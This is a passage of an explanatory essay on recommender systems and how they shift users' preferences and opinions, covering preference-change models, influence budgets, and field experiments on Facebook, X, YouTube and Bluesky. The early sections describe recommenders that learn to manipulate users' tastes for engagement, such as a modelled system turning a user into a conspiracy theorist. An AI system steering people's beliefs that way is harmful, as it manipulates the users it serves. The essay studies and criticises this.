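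How a taste changes can matter as well as what it becomes. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use the term "preference-change preferences" for people's preferences about the methods used to change their tastes. Someone who dislikes mushrooms might welcome recipes but object to subliminal advertising. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users how an item may change them and ask for consent, much as film classification warns viewers about content. They admit that this wouldn't end manipulation, since a recommender could instead manipulate users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences.

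When someone tries opera and discovers she likes it, we can trust her later preferences over her earlier ones because they are better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this test fails for genuine changes of value, where the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. There is then no obvious reason to judge the change by either set of preferences rather than the other.

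Carroll and colleagues (2024) express this difficulty mathematically. A user's state of mind, θ, covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. Each state of mind has its own reward function. In their main example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first rates this at −100, but once converted he rates each further step of conspiracy content at +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's state of mind at the time will convert him, because the total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. The researchers compared eight possible standards. In the table, R(t; θ) is the value of step t as judged by state of mind θ.

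| Standard | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind at each moment | Σ R(t; θₜ) | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Original state of mind | Σ R(t; θ₀) | Can lock people into their first preferences |
| Final state of mind | Σ R(t; θ_final) | Ignores every earlier objection |
| State of mind without the system | Σ E[R(t; θ)], with θ drawn from how she would have developed | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would alone |
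| Every possible state of mind | Only policies with Σ R(t; θ) at least as high as doing nothing, for every θ | Often permits nothing except doing nothing |

A system judged by its user's original preferences gains nothing by changing that standard, but it can still change the user's preferences and leave them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his preferences have changed and he is miserable by the new ones.

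Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. In an invented example, Bob's −100 could be a pupil's dislike of early piano lessons and the +100 his later love of playing. Many people would then approve of the system's influence. The model treats this case and the conspiracy-theory case identically because it leaves out the differences between pianos and conspiracy theories that lead people to judge them differently.

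*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor block legitimate ones. A strong penalty also risks blocking legitimate changes. For example, it would restrain a cooking site that turned a reluctant cook into a keen one.

Ashton and Franklin therefore seem right that a baseline cannot determine whether a change in users' tastes is good or bad. A large departure from the baseline can still show that a recommender is worth investigating, which is closer to what the 2022 study proposed. It is then up to people to debate whether the change was bad, and the users concerned ought to have a say.

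### Capping the influence, or resisting it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will influence people and try to limit how much. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The influence at time t is the distance d between the average preference states that the two policies produce:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

They then set a total budget B and a cap for every step:

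Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for all t

In the gardening illustration, the baseline is the gardening-only feed. Under the gossip strategy, the user's taste for gossip differs from the baseline by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which adds up to 2.8. With a budget of 1 and a cap of 0.4, the strategy breaks both limits.

Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast preferences shift, but its formula uses Δ(t), the whole gap at time t, so a system could open a gap of 0.4 in a single step and stay within the cap. Limiting the speed would require a cap on how much the gap grows from one step to the next. Comparing averages can also miss influence, because a policy with an even chance of pushing someone to either extreme might show none.

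They leave B, δ_max, the distance measure and the baseline open, and say that the right baseline depends on context. For an educational system, the baseline might be a human tutor rather than no system. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when people are already on a harmful path, as in addiction.

Users might instead protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model someone who clicks less when she notices her opinions drifting. Let o₀ be her original opinion, nₜ the average opinion of the people around her and cₜ the position of the recommended content. Her next opinion is

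after a click: oₜ₊₁ = αo₀ + βnₜ + (1 − α − β)cₜ

without a click: oₜ₊₁ = (αo₀ + βnₜ) / (α + β)

where α and β are the weights of her original opinion and of her social circle. Whenever her opinion ends up at least δ away from o₀, she divides her probability of clicking by a number κ greater than 1. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would carry her beyond δ, her probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run.

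Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.3, and she has no social circle, so nₜ is her own previous opinion. If she always clicks, she ends up 43% of the way from her original opinion to the recommended one, since (1 − α − β) / (1 − β) = 0.3 / 0.7. If she resists, she returns to her original opinion. In a network she may not return all the way, because friends who keep clicking pass the influence on to her.

She also loses the content. The model values her outcome as

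λ × (average benefit from clicks) − (1 − λ) × |final opinion − o₀|

so resisting pays only if λ is small enough, which means that she cares more about keeping her opinions than about what she reads. The formula counts every change of opinion as a loss, even one she reached by learning something. It also requires her to notice the drift, and users of X had a poor idea of which values its algorithm favoured.

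### Evidence from live platforms

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Much of the work since the first warnings has also relied on simulation. In another simulation, by Evans and Kasirzadeh, a simple learning system polarised its users because opposing views pushed them further away. Sparr (2022) extended that work to systems built to manipulate people in the thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, but said it was not meant to prove that such manipulation was happening.

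One limit of all these models is that many deployed rankers don't plan ahead. A ranker that scores only the predicted reactions to the next post isn't rewarded for giving up engagement now to make a user more profitable later, so the mechanism in the gardening illustration doesn't apply. It can still change people as a side effect. In the 2022 simulation, the myopic recommender also pulled users away from their original tastes, though less strongly. Short horizons also favour clickbait, which attracts clicks now but erodes users' trust, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. A company may also reintroduce a long horizon unintentionally if it tests several myopic rankers for a month and keeps the one that held users longest.

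Where platforms have tried reinforcement learning, the known effects are modest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* reports that live tests in YouTube's recommender changed watch time by less than 1%. These tests changed one component of a larger system and measured viewing, not taste. They give no evidence that the recommender learned to change its users' tastes, but they could easily have missed slow changes.

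A field experiment on a large short-video platform came closer to observing the feedback loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged users to go to bed. The platform temporarily ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% instead of falling, and overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

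This looks like an induced preference shift, but Luo and colleagues think that many users had liked celebrity content all along and that the recommender had shown them too little of it to detect this. When the campaign made it show them more, they responded, and the platform's estimate of uₜ (in the notation of the 2022 model) changed while uₜ itself did not. As evidence, Luo and colleagues report that the feed changed afterwards and that users who had previously seen more of such content differed from those who had seen less. Their explanation is plausible, but an induced preference shift would also lead to more celebrity videos and more viewing, and a viewing log doesn't record what someone would have liked a month earlier. Some users may therefore have acquired the taste during the campaign.

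Recommendations can also change choices by informing people. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations (2022)* describes a preregistered field experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. Recommended films gained more viewers than exposure alone could explain, and the recommendations changed what users believed about the films and led them to look for more information. A viewer who watches a film because she now expects it to be good has learned something about the film, but her taste in films may not have changed.

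Kanwal and Tran cite broader experiments as evidence of influence, including one in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users and changed the emotions they expressed. Again, expressed emotion is not the same as a lasting preference. To detect an induced shift, researchers would need to measure what people want before and after using a recommender, preferably away from the feed, and compare these users with a randomly assigned group whose recommender behaved differently. Research on chatbots comes closer because it has measured a change in whom people confide in.

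## Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Two large experiments tested whether a feed changes its users' opinions, and their results seem to conflict. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, users who were switched from a ranked feed to a chronological one had much the same political attitudes as other users. On X in 2023, users who were switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one moved towards more conservative opinions.

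### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, led the first experiment with other academics and with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). For three months from 24 September 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

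Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Facebook's chronological feed contained over two-thirds more content from sources Meta had designated untrustworthy than the ranked feed did, but only about half as much uncivil content. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from sources without a clear leaning made up the difference. People with the chronological feed also used Facebook and Instagram less, and spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

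The team had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation, political knowledge and participation, but found no significant change in any of them. Users disliked the other side as much as before, and they were just as divided on issues and just as likely to vote.

Another experiment in the same project, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed reshared posts from a randomly chosen group's feeds for three months. This group saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also ended up knowing less about current events, because more of the reshared news had come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

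*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the filter-bubble hypothesis more directly. The researchers moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 users. The average participant in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 92 out of 255 in the treatment group. Eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, did not detectably change, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. Participants in the treatment group also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which offset a little of the reduction.

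One reason for these results may be that there was little politics to remove. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and most people also hear about politics from television, friends and family. Nyhan and colleagues also warn that adding like-minded content might have polarised people, even though reducing it did not depolarise them. They tested only reductions, for ethical reasons.

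The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small part of the population. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which could influence what those friends reshared. Milli and colleagues add that ranking may change what people write, for example by rewarding politicians for insults. If every user had switched to a chronological feed, fewer people might have posted insults, but an experiment on individual users can't measure that effect.

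Small effects could also add up. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, a former platform researcher estimates that changing Facebook's ranking for a month and a half changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 SD, compared with a nationwide increase of 1.1 SD. If an effect of 0.03 SD recurred every month and a half and never faded, it would reach 1.1 SD in about four and a half years. That assumption is generous, since the effects of political messages usually fade, and the researcher finds other reasons to doubt that social media caused much of the increase. Still, the experiments provide much weaker evidence about the effects of a decade of use than about those of a single autumn.

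### Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta also changed the control group's ranking. It introduced 63 emergency changes, which it called "break glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. These slowed viral content and tightened moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess's paper had not reported these changes. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, when the protection came partly from temporary rules.

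Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess's team had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, and only in the ranked feed, the gap without them would have been about 22%. But the fall began on 3 November, so it covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and adjusting for this gives a gap of about 32%. These estimates are rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the exact dates of most of the measures are not public. They suggest that the emergency measures exaggerated the ranked feed's advantage but probably did not create it.

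Guess and his co-authors acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed if they had compared the usual ranking with some other system. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't address the problem, because the usual ranking itself changed partway through the study.

The criticism matters less for political attitudes if untrustworthy content has little effect on them, and many of the same researchers have since tested this. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut users' exposure to such sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on their attitudes or beliefs, even among those who had seen a lot of this content. The median Facebook user got 1.1% of their content from untrustworthy sources, while 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research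 finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). However, this experiment also took place around the 2020 election, so it can't show what would have happened under the ordinary ranking. The emergency measures also targeted inflammatory and viral posts, which may influence people in other ways.

Critics also question how independent the research was. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that academics who rely on a platform's data and categories give the company too much control over the findings. However, Meta could not block publication, and the academic lead authors had the final say on the analysis. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

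### X in the summer of 2023

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's help. At the time, every user could choose between a chronological "Following" tab and the ranked "For you" tab, which also showed posts from accounts they didn't follow. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers paid people in both groups to use a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks, so some switched the algorithm on, some switched it off and the rest kept the feed they already used.

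The table gives the results for all four groups. The first row is an average score, from 0 to 100, for how much people prioritised policy issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other two rows give the percentage of people who held each view.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
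| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |

Switching the algorithm on raised Republican priorities by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). Agreement that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable rose by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2). A combined index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

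Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, changing the combined index by only 0.02 SD. A shortage of participants does not explain this result, since far more people switched off than on, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 SD. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

The table also shows that people who had just switched the algorithm on ended up with views similar to those of people who had used it all along, and those who switched it off stayed close to that level. Only the people who remained on the chronological feed had different views. This pattern would be expected if the ranked feed changes people's opinions within weeks and the change then persists. But participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, so comparisons between the first two columns and the last two are weaker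 evidence than comparisons within each pair.

### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

The researchers' explanation starts with what the algorithm showed people. They recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts hardly differed (32.0% and 33.0%). The ranked feed still contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The kinds of accounts differed more between the feeds. News organisations' share of posts was lower in the ranked feed (11.3%, compared with 26.7% in the chronological one), and political activists' share was higher (27.3%, compared with 21.5%).

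Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of these activists. The share of conservative activists among the accounts they followed rose by 0.18 standard deviations compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, but the share of liberal accounts did not change significantly. People who switched the algorithm off kept following about the same mix of accounts.

Suppose a man switches to the ranked feed in July, likes a conservative activist's post about border security and follows her. In September he goes back to the chronological feed, which shows posts from everyone he follows, including her. The algorithm no longer selects anything for him, but it has already influenced whom he follows, and he may think of that as entirely his own choice.

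To check this, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. There was no such difference before the experiment. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5, because few participants installed the browser extension that recorded feeds.

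An experiment supports the second half of this explanation, that following someone can change a person's opinions. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. The strongest encouragement was a quiz every two weeks that paid $20 for correct answers about the creators' non-political content. People in the quiz groups watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

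Around the election, these participants held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than people paid to follow creators who avoided politics. In January they were still about 10 percentage points more inclined to direct donations to liberal rather than conservative causes. The political mix of the rest of their social media did not significantly change, so the followed accounts are the most likely cause. Chmel and colleagues also found that creators who rarely discussed politics moved opinions about as much as openly political ones, probably because viewers trusted them more.

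The people who followed non-political creators became more conservative, although those creators gave them no reason to. Chmel and colleagues attribute this to the extra time these people spent on social media while right-leaning content was doing well there. If they are right, this is some evidence that an effect like the one on X also occurred on other platforms a year later.

### How far the two experiments agree

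Guess's team only switched the algorithm off. When Gauthier and colleagues switched it off on X, they also found no effect on attitudes. But their experiment also shows that such a result doesn't rule out the algorithm's influence, because it may have influenced users before it was switched off. Facebook users in 2020 had typically spent years following pages and joining groups, and they kept those pages and groups when they moved to a chronological feed.

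This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Facebook by switching ranking on for people who use a chronological feed. The platforms might also differ for other reasons. Nearly half of the posts in participants' feeds on X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. Facebook's feed in 2020 came mostly from friends, pages and groups that users had already chosen, so it offered fewer chances to discover new activists. Guess's team also surveyed people during a presidential election, when opinions are hard to shift, whereas many participants on X may not have settled on a view of that summer's news about Trump's indictments or Ukraine.

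Neither experiment found an effect on affective polarisation. Feelings towards the parties may be too stable to change in seven weeks. However, later experiments did change these feelings by moving hostile posts up or down a feed.

The result on X also has weaknesses. The effect of switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 of the 4,965 participants, and the finding about followed accounts comes from only 556 who shared their account names. Those numbers are too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. When the researchers nevertheless split the sample by party, Republicans and independents accounted for nearly all of the shift. Yet the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). The group with the larger increase in exposure therefore wasn't the one that shifted more,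 and people who already leaned towards a message seem to have been readier to accept it.

Whether participants kept to their assigned feed is a smaller worry. Most reported their own compliance and had been paid to comply, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for reported compliance, and when they counted only people whose feed they could confirm from the browser.

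It is harder to rule out that the asymmetry arose because people who had chosen a chronological feed were different to begin with. They were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control, which might lead someone both to avoid the default feed and to respond differently to a ranked one.

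The conservative direction of the effect may also be specific to X at that time. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after the experiment. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk owned it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative. The same kind of ranking could push users to the left in another country or on another platform.

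### Filter bubbles on YouTube

Critics have made even stronger accusations against YouTube's recommendations, including that they radicalise viewers. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched one video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. A typical session lasted 23 minutes, and the four experiments included 8,883 people.

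People with slanted recommendations chose more videos from their own side, by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. But the researchers report only minimal changes in attitude across all four experiments, including the fourth, in which they assigned sequences of videos that grew steadily more extreme to imitate a "rabbit hole". Most estimated changes were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the third experiment.

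The treatment changed little of what people watched. With four choices, a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is only a quarter to half of one video per person. Moderates whose first video was liberal rather than conservative did show larger differences in opinion, so the videos could persuade people within a single session. The slanted recommendations may have done little because participants were free to choose and often chose much the same videos anyway. The result is useful evidence against the idea that a modest slant quickly changes people's minds, but Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude effects of long exposure or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

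Liu and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Haroon and others with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led them to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. In another study, automated accounts imitated viewers of extremist videos and then switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations quickly adapted. So recommendations may not keep someone in a bubble for long. Subscriptions might keep them there, as followed accounts did on X, because people who watch extreme channels usually subscribe to them. Nobody knows how often a recommendation first led people to those channels.

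*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025), an audit using simulated viewers, found that Shorts recommendations moved quickly from two political topics to entertainment. Another audit, *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026), reports that automated accounts with male-coded and female-coded viewing habits got similar amounts of political content, but on different issues and with different leanings. Neither audit measured how the recommendations affected people's opinions.

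### The EU's option without profiling

European law already gives users a way to turn personal ranking off. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. In that version, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), automated analysis of a person's data, such as her online behaviour, must not determine what she sees or in what order. Where users have several options, Article 27(3) requires platforms to let them switch directly and easily. EDRi filed a complaint about YouTube under both articles in March 2026.

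The law doesn't require the alternative to be chronological, so a platform could, for instance, rank posts by overall popularity. It also doesn't make the alternative the default. On X, three-quarters of the participants were using the default feed, so an option that users have to look for will probably reach only a minority.

The asymmetry on X suggests a further limit to what switching off the algorithm can do. A user who switches to a chronological feed after years on a ranked one will still see the accounts she found through the ranking. She may see fewer posts from strangers and more from news organisations, but the experiments give little reason to expect her opinions to return to what they were. A popularity ranking that ignored whom she follows would remove those accounts' advantage, but it would also ignore the follows she is happy with.

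The option to turn off a feed's algorithm might do more for people who haven't yet used a ranked feed. On X, people who stayed on the chronological feed did not show the shift seen in those who switched to the ranked feed. This supports asking users to choose a feed when they join, before they have decided whom to follow. Platforms could also show long-standing users which accounts they began to follow after seeing a recommended post, and let them unfollow several at once. Both ideas are extrapolations, since every participant in the X study was already an active user and nobody has tested either measure.

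A chronological feed also has drawbacks. On Facebook, it showed users more content from untrustworthy sources, but less incivility. One reason to offer the choice, even if it doesn't change opinions, is that some people don't want a company to analyse their behaviour. For them, the option works if it is easy to find and stays on.

Other provisions of the DSA address the ranking itself. Freshfields, a law firm, lists duties to assess and reduce the systemic risks that recommender systems create, and to give regulators and approved researchers access to data. This access could help researchers determine how much ranking influences whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues had to ask participants for their account names, and fewer than half provided usable ones. With a platform's own records, researchers could check when each user followed an account and whether a recommendation came first.

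## A Bluesky experiment on what people think others approve of

Neither the Facebook experiment nor the X experiment found that switching the algorithm changed how people felt about the two parties. A feed could still change what its readers believe about other people, such as how much hostility those people tolerate. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, tested this on Bluesky, a social network that resembles X but lets outsiders build their own feeds.

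### How a feed can misrepresent a group

People infer a group's norms from the part of its behaviour they happen to see, and they notice some of that behaviour more than the rest. Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) argue that people are biased towards learning from information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. According to Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, these biases were once useful because copying successful people is efficient and spotting rule-breakers helps a community cooperate. But a ranking system that maximises engagement shows people more of whatever they notice, so the feed stops reflecting how the group behaves.

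In an invented example, a network has 1,000 members. Twenty of them post 20 times a day, and half of their posts are hostile. The other 980 post once a day, and ten of those posts are hostile. In total, 30 people write 210 hostile posts a day, out of 1,380 posts on the network.

| What a reader might count | Calculation | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|
| Members who wrote something hostile | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
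| Posts in a chronological feed | 210 / 1,380 | 15% |
| Posts in a ranked feed that shows hostile posts twice as often | 420 / 1,590 | 26% |
| Posts in a feed that takes at most five a day from each member | 60 / 1,080 | 6% |

A reader who takes the ranked feed as a fair sample will think that about a quarter of the group is hostile. The chronological feed is also misleading, though less so, because it samples posts rather than people. She may then infer that hostility is accepted as well as common, reasoning that members would write fewer such posts if the others minded. The 970 members who wrote nothing hostile may mind a great deal, but she can't see that from the feed.

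### Three feeds around an election

The researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Participants had to log in twice a day and answer a survey every week. *Nature* accepted the plan before the experiment began, and later published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies. The referees changed the study considerably. The team had first planned to give new, anonymous accounts to people who didn't use Bluesky, but one referee objected that these users would have no friends there and no reputation to protect.

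One feed was chronological and drew on all of Bluesky, not only on accounts the participant followed. The engagement-based feed took the posts with the most engagement over the past day and week, and picked those most similar to posts the participant had engaged with before.

The third feed, which the team called "diversified extremity", started with the same engagement predictions, then reordered the political posts. Brady and colleagues moved these posts down if software rated them as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, or if they came from "superposters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours. They moved up posts that the software rated as constructive. Non-political posts kept their engagement ranking.

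The formula from an early pilot, which didn't yet include the superposter penalty, shows how gentle such an adjustment can be:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) / (T + C)

T and C are the software's estimated probabilities that a post is toxic or constructive. The fraction is a weighted average, so it lies between 0.965 and 1.02. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes scores 6.67, the same as a purely constructive post with about 690 likes. Even with this small adjustment, the share of toxic posts in the top 250 fell from 4.3% in the simulated engagement feed to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% among all Bluesky posts at the time.

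The team had originally named this feed "representative diversification" and had capped posts from the user's own side at 75%. Two referees doubted that such a feed was representative of anything. The team replied that the feed was meant to represent Bluesky's users, whereas a chronological feed represents Bluesky's posts, but they dropped the quota and changed the name. Without a quota, the method also works on a platform like Bluesky, which leans heavily to the left and has few conservative posts.

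### What the feeds contained

Brady and colleagues focused mainly on "IME" content, meaning posts that are about political or social groups, moralised, or emotional. The engagement feed contained 5.1% more of it than the chronological feed before the election and 23.1% more afterwards. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that moral outrage and political posts increased most, by roughly 37% before the election. After the election, the engagement feed had 79.2% more outrage and 57.3% more political posts. It also had 13% to 17% more toxic posts.

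Some of these relative increases are small in absolute terms. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), about 6% of all Bluesky posts were toxic and almost 16% contained IME content. The chronological feed roughly matched those rates, so the engagement feed showed about one extra toxic post per hundred and, after the election, nearly four extra IME posts per hundred.

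The diversified feed had about 6% to 7% less IME content than the engagement feed, and consistently less outrage, toxicity and politics. One referee compared this result to a manipulation check, because an algorithm that penalises toxicity will show less of it almost by construction. The authors replied that the drop in IME content was not guaranteed, because moralised or emotional posts, such as a shamefaced apology, need not be toxic. That is a fair reply about IME content, but it doesn't address the drop in toxicity. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team was making no "top-down decision about content itself", which is hard to reconcile with a formula that scores posts for toxicity.

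The new feed also contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although its designers had meant to promote such content. The team found two likely reasons. About 10% of the posts that the software rated as constructive also expressed outrage, typically in an angry sentence added to a reasoned argument, and the engagement feed amplified those posts. Superposters also wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other people, so penalising superposters removed some of both.

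The larger effects after the election may not be due to the election alone. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, partly because people were leaving X. In a sample of about 2,900 accounts, those that had joined since September expressed somewhat more outrage than older ones, though they were no more toxic.

### What readers thought others would accept

To measure descriptive norms, participants estimated each week what percentage of Bluesky posts were political, emotional or toxic. For the prescriptive norm, they rated how appropriate other people on Bluesky would find it for them to post toxic political content, from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate).

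A referee pointed out that these answers alone could not show whether people misperceived the norm. A feed that makes people think others are more tolerant of toxic posts may make their belief more or less accurate. The team therefore also asked participants how appropriate they themselves found such posts, and used those answers to measure the real norm.

The table shows differences in average answers, in points. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

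| | Engagement vs chronological, before election | After election | Diversified vs engagement, before election | After election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of political posts | −3.22* | −0.98 | −0.09 | −0.80 |
| Estimated share of toxic posts | −3.75* | −1.28 | +1.52 | +0.76 |
| Others' approval of toxic posts | −5.19* | −4.78* | +3.42* | +3.13 |
| Own approval of toxic posts | −4.15* | −4.05* | +3.93* | +3.66* |

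The theory predicts that people who see more toxic posts will think such posts are more common and more accepted. The engagement feed showed its readers more toxic posts but had the opposite effect. Before the election, its readers gave lower estimates of how common toxic posts were, and throughout the study they thought others approved of such posts less.

In an analysis that adjusted for how often people logged in, readers of the chronological feed put others' tolerance about 2 points too high before the election. Readers of the engagement feed put it about 3 points too low, and readers of the diversified feed were almost exactly right. Brady attributes the low estimates to the angry replies that toxic posts often attract, because readers see a fight and conclude that the community disapproves. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it. Northwestern's press release quotes Brady as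 saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, which is the reverse of what the tables show.

The new feed made people's beliefs more accurate by leading them to think that others were more tolerant of toxic posts. Its readers also approved of such posts more themselves than readers of the engagement feed did. Correcting misperceptions may therefore not make a platform more civil, because a user who learns that her peers don't much mind abuse has one less reason to hold back.

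The evidence for this correction is also weaker than the evidence for the error. Another referee asked why the researchers had not adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, since some results will look significant by chance. They replied that they had predicted the direction of their main effects in advance and were looking for a pattern across outcomes, so they adjusted only the exploratory tests. With eight main outcomes about perceptions, a simple adjustment would require a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the feeds had no effect) below about 0.006. The engagement feed's effect on perceptions of others' approval before the election meets that threshold, with a p-value below 0.001, but the diversified feed's improvement does not, with a p-value of 0.027.

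Readers of every feed were much further off about how common toxic posts were. Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts by about 33 percentage points. The engagement feed's lower estimates were therefore slightly closer to the truth, although the supplement describes its overall effect on these estimates as a loss of accuracy. The scale may have inflated the estimates, because its end labels described how much toxic content participants saw, not how much there was. But if even half of the 33-point error is real, it is still several times larger than any difference between the feeds, so most of it must have come from something else.

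On the simulated platform in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, by contrast, engagement-based ranking led participants to overestimate how common IME posts were. A "bridging" algorithm, which favours posts that appeal across political camps, reduced this content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was. Making a feed calmer therefore doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The field experiment may not have reproduced the laboratory result because Bluesky's users already had impressions of their own, whereas people on an unfamiliar platform have little to go on except the feed.

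### Dislike, enjoyment and behaviour

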